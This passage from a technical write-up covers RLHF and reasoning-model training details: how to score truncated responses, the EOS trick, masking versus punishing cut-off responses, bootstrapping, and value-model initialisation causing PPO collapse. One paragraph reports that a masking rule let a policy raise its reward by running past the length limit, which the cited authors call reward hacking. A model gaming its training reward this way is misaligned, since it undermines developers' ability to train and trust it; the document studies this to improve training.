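A high correlation is therefore little evidence that a developer can use the scores as values. If every prefix scored five points too low, as the early tokens in Huang and colleagues' summary might suggest, the correlation would be the same. That shift would not harm reward-guided decoding if all the candidates had the same length.

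The appropriate score for an incomplete text also depends on how the score will be used. Nath and colleagues point out that their second reward model can give a high score to a partial text that is likely to turn out well, which is useful for choosing between continuations. They note that for something like creative writing, a developer may instead want every incomplete text to score low.

Even the pairs that Xie and colleagues used are an imperfect test for decoding. People compared two separately written responses, whereas a decoding program usually compares candidates that share everything except the last few words, so the differences it has to detect are probably smaller. A more direct test is whether choosing candidates by prefix score leads to better finished responses, according to a judge other than the reward model.

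*Adaptive Blockwise Search* suggests that reward model scores are informative even for the opening of a response. It generated several candidates for each 32-token block and kept the one with the highest score. GPT-4.1 then compared the finished response with one from the same model without guidance. On HH-RLHF, a guided 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 81% of comparisons when the number of candidates fell from 64 for the first block to 8 for the last, and 73% when the order was reversed. The extra early candidates would not have helped if first-block scores were noise. Averaged over three versions of each schedule, putting more candidates early was better for seven of the eight language models tested.

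However, the judge considered only harmlessness, which is often clear from the first few words of a response to a dangerous request, because the response either refuses or starts to help. Early scores may be much less useful when the quality of a response depends on how it ends.

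## What score should a cut-off response receive in PPO?

PPO needs a reward for every response in a batch, including truncated ones. The usual code reads the score just before the first padding token, but a response that fills all the available space has no padding. For such responses, a 2024 code sample by vwxyzjn, the GitHub account that hosts Huang and colleagues' code, reads the score at the last token, whatever it is. The *Reward Usages* part of the manual for vLLM, a popular program for running models, also gives the last token as the default position.

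Developers have to decide whether to use this untrained score, change it or leave the response out of training.

### From the full stop to the EOS token

The fixed penalty is older than the EOS trick. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to continue a passage in a particular style, for example with vivid description. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, and the code kept sampling even after an EOS token, so a full stop served as the sign of a proper ending. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced this code in 2023, describe three steps:

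1. Find the first full stop at or after token 16 and delete everything after it.
2. Score the remaining text with the reward model.
3. If there is no full stop between tokens 16 and 24, replace the score with −1.

Ziegler and colleagues called the full stop a crude approximation of the end of a sentence and used it mainly to make the texts easier for people to compare. They showed people only continuations that passed the test, so the reward model had no human judgements of those that failed. The score of −1 meant that PPO didn't have to rely on the reward model's scores for these failures.

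The code rescaled the reward model's output so that responses from the original language model had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1. The penalty score of −1 was therefore one standard deviation below the original model's average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of the original model's responses would score lower.

The version with an EOS token comes from OpenAI's later work on Reddit summaries, by Stiennon and colleagues (2020). Huang and colleagues noticed that the released model's summaries always had fewer than 48 tokens and always ended with an EOS token. In the procedure they reconstructed to explain this, the code always samples 48 tokens, cuts the text at the first EOS token and scores what is left. If there is no EOS token, it assigns a score of −1. Because the 2019 code did something similar, they suspect that OpenAI used this last step, and they adopted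 it in their own runs.

They give two reasons for the trick: it guarantees a defined reward, and it encourages shorter responses. Both reasons make sense for Reddit summaries, where the length limit matched the longest human-written reference, so a summary that exceeded it was too long anyway. In general chat, however, a response may reach the limit because the question needs a long answer, and the trick gives it the same score as a response that repeats one sentence until it is cut off.

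Ivison and colleagues use the trick for general chat, with a much lower score, such as −10. They also compared their PPO code with five earlier open-source systems (Quark, Rainier, Crystal, FG-RLHF and AlpacaFarm), none of which used the trick. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues report a run without it, so how much it helps is unknown. Huang and colleagues found that their final models always learned to end their summaries, but they credit this to a separate padding token.

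### What each rule teaches the policy

A truncated response contains no EOS token, so PPO can't directly reward or punish the decision to stop. A low score reduces the probability of the tokens the policy wrote, which leaves a little more probability for every other token, including EOS. Finished responses in the same batch can directly encourage stopping, because their EOS tokens can receive a positive advantage.

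The simplest rule is to keep the reward model's score for the fragment. If the reward model scores unfinished text low, as Huang and colleagues' models mostly did, the policy learns to finish its responses without any explicit penalty. If the reward model gives longer text higher scores, the policy may learn to write up to the limit. The score also depends on exactly where the limit cuts the text. In Lambert's word-by-word example, a single word could change the score by more than two points. The policy has little control over where the cut falls, so this part of the reward is mostly noise.

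Another rule is to append an EOS token and then score the text, so that the score reflects the fragment's own quality. A response that lacks only its last sentence can still score much better than one that repeats itself. But if the reward model fails to detect the missing ending and scores 1,000 good tokens almost as highly as a complete response, the policy loses little reward by failing to stop, because the code adds the EOS token for it.

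A pipeline may add an end-of-sequence (EOS) token to a cut-off response without anyone having decided that it should. Many reward models expect a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking, and the template usually closes the assistant's turn with an end marker. A pipeline can also remove the token by accident. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a reward model that read its score at the EOS token. The tokenizer cut long texts from the right and did not put the token back, despite a setting that should have added it. Two of the five texts in the printed batch had lost it. In PPO, the same fault would cut off a finished response before it reached the reward model, and checking the policy's own output for an EOS token would not detect it.

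Replacing the scores of truncated responses with a fixed value, as in the EOS trick, avoids relying on the reward model for those responses. But every truncated response then gets the same score, so the policy learns nothing from the scores about which of them was better. If every response in a batch is truncated, only the KL penalties and the value model's errors distinguish one response from another.

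Subtracting a penalty preserves the differences between fragments' scores, but it also preserves any errors in those scores. In Lambert's example, the fragment that stopped before its verb would still outscore the finished question after a penalty of 1.

Dropping truncated responses from the batch removes the unreliable scores but biases what remains. Suppose the policy has two ways of answering a prompt. The short style always finishes and scores 2. The long style scores 3 when it finishes but hits the limit half the time. If the code drops the failures, training sees an average of 3 for the long style and moves the policy towards it. If it scores them at −1, the long style averages 1 and the short style wins. Dropping truncated responses also wastes the computation that went into writing them. (Developers of long reasoning models have a version of this choice to make, with other length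 penalties available.)

### How low should the penalty be?

A fixed score for cut-off responses works as a penalty only if finished responses score higher. Huang and colleagues report a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's scores for several responses to one Reddit post. The supervised model's summary, which ends properly, scores −3.42, and the human-written reference scores −1.66. The base model, which has had no fine-tuning, repeats itself until the length limit cuts it off at "You're in a", and scores −6.72.

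| Rule for the cut-off response | Its reward | Compared with the finished summary at −3.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the score | −6.72 | Lower |
| Replace it with −1 | −1 | Higher |
| Replace it with −10 | −10 | Lower |
| Subtract 1 | −7.72 | Lower |
| Multiply by 0.5 | −3.36 | Higher |
| Multiply by 0 | 0 | Higher |

Replacing the score with −1 raises it by 5.72 points and puts the cut-off text above even the human-written summary. Multiplying has a similar problem, because moving a negative score towards zero raises it. This example uses only one post and doesn't measure the effect of training. The cut-off text also comes from a base model rather than a policy during PPO, and it would be a poor summary even with an ending.

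A reward of −1 can encourage unfinished text early in training and discourage it later, because its effect depends on what the value model predicts. Suppose the value model predicts −3.42 just before the last token. Ignoring the KL penalty, a reward of −1 gives that token an advantage of 2.42, so PPO makes it more likely. Later in training, the policy might write summaries like the PPO model's in the same example, which scores 2.87. If the prediction rises to that level, the advantage is −3.87, and PPO makes the token less likely.

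Normalisation can change whether a cut-off response scores below a finished one. Suppose the supervised model's summaries average −3 with a standard deviation of 2, and the developer rescales the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The finished summary moves from −3.42 to −0.21, so a fixed score of −1 for cut-off responses, which was above it before, is now below it. A fixed −10 would be ten standard deviations below average.

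Huang and colleagues shift the reward model's scores so that the reference responses average 0, but they don't rescale the spread. Without that shift, retraining the model on the same data could turn a fixed score of −1 from a harsh penalty into a good score. Across the four random seeds for their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model, the average score on the validation set had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, while the scores from one model had a spread of about 1.4 points.

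For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the validation scores averaged 4.8, with a standard deviation of 1.9 and a minimum of −3.0. If the scores were shifted to average 0, the minimum would be about −7.8, so a fixed score of −10 would be lower than every summary's score. A fixed score of −1 would be only about half a standard deviation below average, and about 30% of summaries would score lower if the scores were normally distributed.

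Normalising scores across the whole dataset still doesn't put every prompt on the same scale. Finished responses to one prompt may average −3 and those to another 3, so a fixed score of −1 for cut-off responses would be above average for the first prompt and far below average for the second. Setting the penalty relative to finished responses to the same prompt would avoid this, but it requires scoring several responses per prompt.

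Rescaling has to come before the penalty for unfinished responses. PPO code often "whitens" the rewards or advantages in a batch, which means rescaling them using the batch's own mean and standard deviation. Whitening rewards preserves their order, so if an unfinished response has already received −1 and a finished one −3.42, the unfinished one will still rank higher afterward.

A very low score makes a cut-off response more likely to rank below finished ones, and it may explain why Ivison and colleagues could leave their rewards unnormalised. They found PPO quite robust to reward models with different output ranges. But when rewards are whitened, an extreme score can shrink the other differences in the batch. If one of 64 responses is truncated and gets −10, while the other 63 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the whole batch is 1.59. Whitening then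 shrinks the differences between finished responses to 63% of their original size. With six truncated responses, it shrinks them to a third. Ivison and colleagues whiten the advantages of individual tokens, not whole-response rewards, so the effect in their runs would differ in size.

A reasonable score for a cut-off response is somewhat below the scores of nearly all finished responses, such as three or four standard deviations below average after normalisation. Developers can check that a score is low enough before training by scoring a few hundred finished responses from the supervised model.

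### What the libraries do by default

Three open-source libraries, TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, show how much of this is left to the user.

Hugging Face's TRL library now keeps its PPO code in an experimental section. Its guide, *PPO Trainer*, recommends penalizing responses that lack an EOS token, although the penalty is off by default. The guide calls this the EOS trick, but the code subtracts a positive number from the score instead of replacing the score. The trainer also applies no stop token by default. The guide's test run on Reddit summaries turns on both settings, with a penalty of 1. GPT-4o mini preferred the resulting summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the supervised model's. This shows that the recipe as a whole works, but it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. The trainer also logs the number of EOS tokens, which can show how many responses are finishing.

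OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, for version 0.10.2, describes a setting for responses cut off by the length limit. A value from 0 to 1 multiplies the reward, while a negative value replaces it. The guide's example of a replacement, −0.5, works when a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, since both are higher. With a learned reward model, −0.5 may be higher than the scores of many finished responses, and multiplying by less than 1 raises any negative score, as in the table above. The guide's example launch command, which trains on mathematics with a checker, doesn't use this setting. By default, OpenRLHF clips raw rewards to between −10 and 10.

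In verl, the default route for a scalar reward model has no rule for truncation. The code shown in Ding's *Reward Loop* (2026) sends the question and the response to the reward model and returns the score. A separate component called a reward manager can penalize overlong responses, but the scalar reward model's route bypasses it, so selecting that manager would not change these scores. A developer who wants the EOS trick has to supply a custom reward function.

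With a scalar reward model and default settings, TRL and verl both train on whatever score the fragment gets. Naming only the library doesn't tell readers how a paper treated truncated responses. The paper needs to give the length limit, the rule for truncated responses, and the share of responses that reached the limit.

### When the model never learns to stop

All these rules assume that the policy sometimes produces an EOS token. It may never do so if supervised fine-tuning also used EOS as the padding token, because the loss then skips the real EOS token along with the padding. Reusing EOS this way is common because many language models have no padding token, and an older PPO guide in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* did it.

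PPO can't easily fix a policy that almost never samples an EOS token, because nearly every response gets the same fixed penalty and there are few finished responses to reinforce. Lowering the penalty from −1 to −10 doesn't help, because it doesn't add finished responses to the batch.

The same shortcut can change where the code reads the score. If the padding and EOS tokens are the same, a function that reads the score just before the first padding token treats the real EOS token as padding and reads the score at the last word or punctuation mark instead. In the summary that Huang and colleagues scored token by token, the reward would be 0.24 instead of 0.65. If the reward model was trained with the same code, PPO reads the score at the same position as in training, though the score no longer reflects the EOS token. If it was trained with a separate padding token, PPO reads the score at an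 untrained position even for finished responses.

A dedicated padding token avoids both problems. Using the EOS token for padding is also safe if the code records the length of each text and excludes only the tokens after the text from the loss. A user in the Hugging Face forum thread *Why does the falcon QLoRA tutorial code use eos_token as pad_token?* planned a smaller fix that puts the first EOS token in each sequence back into the loss. This works for a single response with padding on the right. If the padding is on the left, the first EOS token is padding, and the real EOS token stays excluded.

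## Should training punish, ignore or continue cut-off responses?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from reasoning models trained in 2025 and 2026 with verifiable rewards, not from RLHF with a learned reward model. These models write thousands of tokens before answering, so they often hit the length limit. A response cut off before its final answer gets the same score as a wrong one.

Developers set low length limits because long responses take a lot of compute. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of DeepScaleR, a project that started with a limit of 8K tokens and raised it to 16K and then 24K. The project used about 3,800 GPU-hours, against an estimated 70,000 for training at the full length throughout.

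When the token limit is low, punishing cut-off responses makes the score depend on length as well as quality. A correct derivation that needs 9,000 tokens scores zero under an 8,000-token limit. *PAEC* (2026), which used a limit of 3,072 tokens, describes this as a selection pressure against long responses. About a tenth of its responses hit the limit at the start of training, and the share fell as the policy adapted.

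He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, express the problem as a product. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, then for each prompt

expected reward = (chance of finishing) × (accuracy of finished responses).

Suppose 60% of responses finish and 70% of those are correct, which gives an expected reward of 0.42. The policy can raise this to 0.49 by finishing 70% of the time, or by raising its accuracy to 82%. In the run that He and colleagues describe, reward rose over the first 100 steps mainly because fewer responses hit the limit, while the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply. Accuracy could fall even if the reasoning didn't get worse, because hard problems tend to need long responses, and these lower the average as more of them finish.

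### One group of four responses

GRPO computes each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, so a cut-off response can affect the advantages of the finished ones. Suppose the policy samples four responses, of which two are correct, one is wrong, and one reaches the length limit.

| Rule for the cut-off response | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
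|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish: score it 0, like a wrong answer | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mask after: score it 0, then set its advantage to 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mask before: leave it out of the group's average | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Punish harder: score it −1 | +0.90 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

Masking removes the cut-off response from the policy update. If the response is masked after advantages are computed ("mask after"), it still lowers the group's average, so the finished responses have a positive total advantage and the policy gets some encouragement to finish. If it is masked before they are computed ("mask before"), the advantages of the finished responses add up to zero and that encouragement disappears. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a harsher punishment, which leaves a finished wrong answer close to the group's average,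 so the policy learns less from it.

On an easier prompt, all three finished responses might be correct. Punishment then gives them +0.58 each and the cut-off response −1.73, and the only difference the policy can learn from is length. Under "mask before", the three remaining rewards are identical, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

### Results from training runs

He and colleagues compared punishment with both kinds of masking. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and set an 8K limit, which cut off about 40% of responses at first. With "mask before", finished responses became more accurate, but overall accuracy fell and the share of cut-off responses rose. He and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking. The arithmetic above would also suggest this result, because that rule does not discourage running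 past the limit. "Mask after" gave results between the other two.

The three models then tied on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition mathematics test, with a 32K-token limit, but the punished model used far fewer tokens. In the full training run, which also used punishment, the 8K stage cut the average response from about 12.5K tokens to 5.4K at similar accuracy. Both length and accuracy rose once the limit went up to 16K. Since punishment saved tokens and did no visible harm later, He and colleagues left masking out of their final recipe.

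In contrast, *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that punishing sound reasoning only for its length can confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. In training that started from a 32-billion-parameter base model with no fine-tuning, masking cut-off responses raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36.

*DAPO* also introduces a gradual length penalty, which the code adds to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. For a response of |y| tokens, the penalty is

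- 0 if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache,
- ((L_max − L_cache) − |y|) / L_cache if L_max − L_cache < |y| ≤ L_max,
- −1 if |y| > L_max.

With L_max = 20,480 and L_cache = 4,096, the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. A correct response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty zone and scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct response at the limit scores 0, which is still higher than any wrong one. The penalty also applies to responses that finish late. Those contain an EOS token, so training can directly reward stopping a little earlier.

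Adding this penalty raised the score from 38 to 41, after another change had raised it from 36 to 38. These gains come from adding one technique at a time, so they may depend on the order. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AIME 2024 score has a standard deviation of 1.2 points when each problem gets 32 attempts, as in *DAPO*. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a gain of six points is clear, but a gain of three may be partly noise. Variation between training runs would add more noise.

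### Why the results differ

The length limit explains part of the disagreement. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in stages, raising the limit from 8K to 32K tokens, and compared masking with punishment at each stage. Masking helped noticeably at 8K, where about 30% of responses were cut off at first. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, punishment was better, by 1.2 points on AIME 2024 and 2.9 points on a coding test, LiveCodeBench v6. The punished model stayed ahead even with 64K tokens to answer, so it hadn't just adapted to the 32K limit. However, each stage started from the previous stage's best model, which had been trained with masking, so the result supports punishing late in training, not from the beginning.

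Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found a similar pattern with 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, where masking helped a lot at 8K and little at 20K. They found that the text cut off at 20K often repeated itself or never ended, so a low score is fair for much of it. At 8K, more of the cut-off text was ordinary reasoning that needed more room, and a low score is a mistake for much of it.

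This doesn't explain why masking brought no gain in accuracy for Skywork, whose 8K limit cut off a larger share of responses than AceReason-Nemotron's did. The two projects used different starting models, data and training settings, and neither paper tests which of these mattered. Both papers suggest that a tight limit early in training needn't hurt later performance. When Liu, Yang and colleagues skipped the 8K stage, their model reached 51.8% on AIME 2025 after the 16K stage, compared with 56.7% when they included it.

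Masking might also affect whether a model learns to stop. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that without masking, endlessly repetitive text made up a growing share of overlong responses. With masking, the share fell and stayed low. They suggest that masking helps the model distinguish a finished response from a cut-off one. But the share could also grow without any increase in the number of repetitive responses, if punishment mostly eliminates ordinary long answers.

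*VL Norm* (2025) tried *DAPO*'s masking and its gradual penalty separately when training a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle, and neither was effective. Masking produced the longest responses and the gradual penalty the shortest, which limited exploration.

Masking only some cut-off responses may be better than masking all or none of them. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a paper on coding models, masks a response that reaches the length limit unless it is repetitive or its answer is incorrect. This was more stable than either alternative and ended with higher performance. However, higher masking rates made responses grow longer and lose diversity more quickly.

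### When the limit is not a real ending

Reinforcement learning researchers faced this problem before it arose in language models. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between a time limit that belongs to the task and one that is there only for convenience in training. If a game lasts three minutes, nothing after the third minute counts, and the player should know how much time remains. But if a robot is meant to walk indefinitely and training resets it every few seconds, the training code should estimate the reward that would have followed instead of treating the reset as a failure.

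For a single step with reward r, leading to a new state s′, the value model's target is

- r if the task really ended,
- r + γV(s′) otherwise, including when time ran out.

Filling in the missing future with a prediction is called bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues used it in a simulated hopping task, training with episodes of only 200 steps, and the resulting policy could hop for at least a million steps.

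Whether a token limit belongs to the task depends on how people will use the model. A 200-token limit in a text-message service is part of the task, while an 8K limit that will rise to 16K next week is just a convenience. If the limit is fixed, a policy can in principle infer how much room is left from the length of its text so far. It can't do so if the limit changes between stages and the prompt doesn't mention it.

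*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), also from ByteDance, applies bootstrapping to language models. It sets the value after the cut equal to the value just before the last token, on the assumption that one more token would barely change it. Suppose an unfinished response has values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 before its last three tokens, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95.

| Treatment of the cut | δ for the three tokens | Advantages |
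|---|---|---|
| A failure with reward 0 | 0.2, 0.1, −0.6 | −0.25, −0.47, −0.60 |
| An interruption | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.295, 0.10, 0 |

The same text gets negative advantages under one treatment and zero or positive ones under the other. The assumption about the last token has little effect on most of the response, because with λ = 0.95 the influence of a later δ fades over about 20 tokens. Even in a finished response, the final reward has almost no direct weight 200 tokens earlier (0.95^200 is about 0.00004). Nearly all the advantages depend on the value model either way, so bootstrapping works only if the value model predicts well. The method can also leave the newest tokens, which have the least reliable estimates, out of the policy update.

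The system writes up to 8K tokens per response in each training step, with an overall limit of 24K. Finished responses make room for new prompts, and unfinished ones continue in the next step. The policy trains on the tokens it has just written, but the value model trains only on finished responses, where the real reward is known. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 62 on AIME 2024, against 50 for *DAPO* and 60 for an earlier PPO system, and training was up to 2.5 times as efficient. Those comparisons cover whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of learning from unfinished text.

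### Saving a response to finish later

A pipeline can also continue a cut-off response later and score it once it is complete. According to *APRIL* (2025), the term "partial rollout" comes from the report on Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model. The Kimi k1.5 training system stored unfinished responses and resumed them in a later step, which made training with 128K tokens practical. With this approach, most cut-offs only delay the reward, and only responses that reach the overall limit still need a rule.

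Continuing a cut-off response complicates training because several versions of the policy may have written it. PPO compares each token's probability under the new policy with its probability when the token was sampled, so the system has to save the original probabilities. *SortedRL* (2026) stores them with the text. It also has a stricter mode that discards unfinished text and restarts the prompt, so that each response comes from a single policy. That mode could favour short responses, because it makes a new attempt at the prompt whenever a response runs long.

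Postponing long responses can also skew the training data. Responses to easy prompts finish first, and *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) notes that the difficulty of the data then shifts over time. Its solution is to generate responses for later batches in advance but train on a batch only once its longest response has finished.

Some of the largest training systems now resume unfinished responses. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system that can stop a response at any token, switch to an updated policy and continue from the saved internal state. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) combines resumed responses with a correction for text that an older policy wrote.

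### Stopping failing responses on purpose

A training system can also cut responses off before they reach any limit. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, argue that once a solution has gone irreparably wrong, the rest of it wastes computation and adds noise to the advantages. Their method looks for signs of failure while the policy writes. At each token it computes

g(t) = log-probability of the most likely token − log-probability of the chosen token.

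The code rescales this gap, averages it over recent tokens and compares the average with a threshold that rises with the value model's prediction. A run of unlikely tokens is therefore less likely to end a response if the value model predicts success. When the average crosses the threshold, the code stops the response and assigns it −1. The code adjusts the threshold to stop about a quarter of responses.

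On a 7-billion-parameter model with an 8K limit, this method used 22% fewer tokens than ordinary PPO. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 85.8% on AMC 2023 and from 85.4% to 87.4% on MATH-500, two other mathematics tests. The gain on AIME 2024, from 45.3% to 46.3%, is small enough to be noise. Stopping responses at random at the same rate gave 42.4% on AIME 2024, and removing the −1 penalty gave 43.7%, so both the choice of where to stop and the penalty seem to matter.

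Li, Zhou and colleagues counted mistakes by letting responses continue past the point where the rule would have stopped them. On average, 2.7% of all responses in a batch met the rule for stopping but went on to reach a correct answer. If the system stopped a quarter of all responses, as intended, about one in nine of those stopped would have been correct. The paper elsewhere defines the rate as a share of correct responses, which would make the one-in-nine figure lower. The method also has trouble with confident errors, because the gap is almost zero when a model is confident in a wrong step.

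### What carries over to learned reward models

The comparisons of masking and punishment above used checkers rather than reward models, so applying their results to RLHF relies partly on argument. Ignoring cut-off responses biases training towards styles that often hit the length limit, whether the reward comes from a checker or a reward model.

Punishment is riskier with a learned reward model. The EOS trick gives cut-off responses a fixed score, and a badly chosen one can be higher than the scores of many finished responses. Masking may also be riskier if the reward model favours long answers, because it removes the penalty for crossing the limit. However, a limit of 1,024 tokens cuts off few ordinary chat responses, so the choice may matter less in chat than in mathematics.

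Continuing a response works with any kind of reward, and it avoids using the reward model to score a fragment. Bootstrapping also avoids scoring fragments, but it uses the value model's prediction instead, which may have its own errors.

### Which rule to use

Punishment makes sense when the limit is part of the task or when shorter answers are a goal. The simplest version, zero reward past a target length, seems to be enough. *DLER* (2025) compared it with more elaborate length penalties and found its balance between accuracy and length competitive or better. Punishment is also reasonable when the limit is so generous that most cut-off responses are repetitive.

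Training can use a milder rule for agents, because an agent may complete its task before the run is cut off. For example, a coding agent may fix a bug before running out of turns, and a test can confirm the fix. *FrogNano* (2026) gives such runs a reward of 0.5, compared with up to 1 for a run that succeeds and finishes normally, and 0 for a failure.

Masking cut-off responses is suitable when a temporary limit interrupts many good ones, especially early in training. It is safer if those responses still count in the group's average, and the developer should monitor whether their share grows. If the training system can save unfinished responses, continuing them is better than punishing or masking them, because the eventual reward reflects the whole answer. Bootstrapping is appropriate when waiting for responses to finish would take too long and the value model has proved accurate on finished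 responses.

A developer who isn't sure which case applies can continue a few hundred cut-off responses under a much higher limit and score the results. If half are correct, punishing cut-off responses would mislabel half of them. If nearly all are wrong or never end, masking would protect few good responses.

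## What happens when the value model starts from the reward model?

A copy of the reward model is a natural choice for the starting weights of PPO's value model because it already reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. The main alternative is the supervised model with a new scalar head, whose first predictions are close to arbitrary. Huang and colleagues copied the reward model, as OpenAI had done in its work on Reddit summaries. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common practice when a reward model is available.

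A value model copied from the reward model initially gives incomplete responses the same scores as the reward model does. These scores affect PPO's first updates even if the pipeline gives a reward only at the end of the response.

### Prefix scores in the advantage formula

Suppose the first PPO batch contains the summary that Huang and colleagues scored token by token. The score was −4.87 after the first token and 0.65 at the EOS token. With a copied value model, −4.87 is the predicted reward just before the second token. At λ = 1, and ignoring the KL penalty, the second token's advantage is

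A = 0.65 − (−4.87) = 5.52.

An advantage of 5.52 would normally mean that this token was 5.52 points better than the policy's average choice. But any second token whose summary ended at 0.65 would get the same advantage, and one that led to a much worse summary, scoring −2, would still get an advantage of 2.87.

The last four tokens show what λ changes.

| Token | Value before it | Advantage, λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0 |
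|---|---|---|---|---|
| me | −4.63 | 5.28 | 4.91 | 0.70 |
| alone | −3.93 | 4.58 | 4.44 | 2.10 |
| ? | −1.83 | 2.48 | 2.46 | 2.07 |
| EOS | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

At λ = 0, each advantage is the change in the score, which amounts to a form of reward shaping. At λ = 0.95, each advantage mostly reflects score changes over about the next 20 tokens.

### The collapse in long reasoning

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, argue that this starting point makes PPO fail for models that reason at length. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Following common practice, they started the value model from a reward model and set λ to 0.95. Responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy on AIME fell.

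They note that the reward model is trained to score responses only at the EOS token. They argue that it gives earlier tokens lower scores because the text up to that point is less complete. The values therefore rise along the response, most of the δs in the GAE formula are positive, and the advantages are too high. When they plotted advantages by position, the earliest tokens had the largest upward bias. They conclude that the policy learns to favour early tokens and so writes shorter responses.

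### Does the bias explain the shorter responses?

The last step of that argument has a gap, because a positive advantage makes a token more likely relative to other tokens at the same position, but doesn't make early positions more likely than late ones.

Suppose the policy has a 1% chance of stopping at some point, and the value there is 5 points too low. The error adds 5 to the advantage of whichever token the policy samples. The average push on the EOS token's logit, the raw number behind its probability, is

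0.01 × 5 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 5 × (−0.01) = 0.

The rare large pushes towards stopping cancel the frequent small pushes away from it. More generally, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) show in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that at λ = 1 the expected update is correct however wrong the value model is. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that a poor value model may still make each update noisier. PPO's clipping also makes the cancellation inexact.

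The cancellation fails when λ is below 1, as it was in the runs that collapsed. According to Schulman and colleagues, a λ below 1 adds bias if the value function is inaccurate. Yuan and colleagues claim that an arbitrary value function adds no bias at any λ, but their derivation removes only the value at the current token and leaves the predictions for later tokens in the formula.

This bias could shorten responses in a different way from the one Yuan and colleagues describe. Suppose the value model predicts −4 for all unfinished text, and the policy can either stop now with a wrong answer or write 200 more tokens and get the answer right.

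| Choice | Final reward | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Continue | 1 | 5 | 0.0002 |

At λ = 0.95, stopping with a wrong answer gets a large positive advantage, while the first token of the successful continuation gets almost none. This is because the values are too low throughout the response, not because they rise along it. Plotting the advantages of EOS tokens alone would help test whether this happened.

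Many PPO programs normalise (whiten) the advantages across a batch, which can make the problem worse. In a batch of 1,000-token responses with wrong answers and values of −4 throughout, normalising raises the EOS token's advantage from 3 to about 10. It also lowers the advantages of tokens far from the end from about 0 to −0.2, so PPO discourages those tokens. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) warn in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that subtracting the mean can turn a positive advantage negative, and that dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies errors. They found that the default recipe of verl, the library Yuan and colleagues used, normalises advantages, so the collapsed runs probably did too.

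At λ = 1, normalisation doesn't create a preference for stopping, because subtracting nearly the same number from every advantage has no average effect. It can help if the code averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses, which *VAPO* (2025), ByteDance's follow-up to this work, describes as earlier practice. With that averaging, an erroneous advantage of 5 contributes 0.05 per token in a 100-token response but 0.005 in a 1,000-token one, which favours short responses at any λ. Normalisation subtracts the batch mean, so it removes an error that is the same for every token.

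Yuan and colleagues rule out the reward as a cause of the collapse because a rule that checks answers is unlikely to prefer short responses. A length limit can favour short responses by itself, but GRPO reached 35.8% on AIME with the same 8K limit, so the limit alone doesn't explain the collapse.

### Value pretraining and separate lambdas

Yuan and colleagues propose two changes to PPO and call the result VC-PPO. The first is value pretraining, which corrects the value model before the policy starts to change:

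1. Freeze the policy and sample responses from it.
2. Train the value model to predict, at every token, the reward that the response actually received.
3. Continue until the value loss and related measures settle, then start PPO with the resulting value model.

The value loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast phase as the predictions moving into the right range, and the slow phase as the model learning which tokens help.

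The second change is to use separate λs for the policy and the value model. With λ = 0.95, the actual reward has a weight of only about 0.6% in the value model's training target 100 tokens before the end. The rest comes from the value model's own predictions at later tokens, so early errors can persist. VC-PPO sets λ to 1 for the value model, so the target at every token is the actual reward. The policy keeps a λ below 1 because less noisy advantages speed up its training.

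The paper reports that AIME accuracy rose from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the first figure comes from runs with an 8K limit and the second from a 16K limit. With an 8K limit throughout, the results were:

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO without separate λs | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

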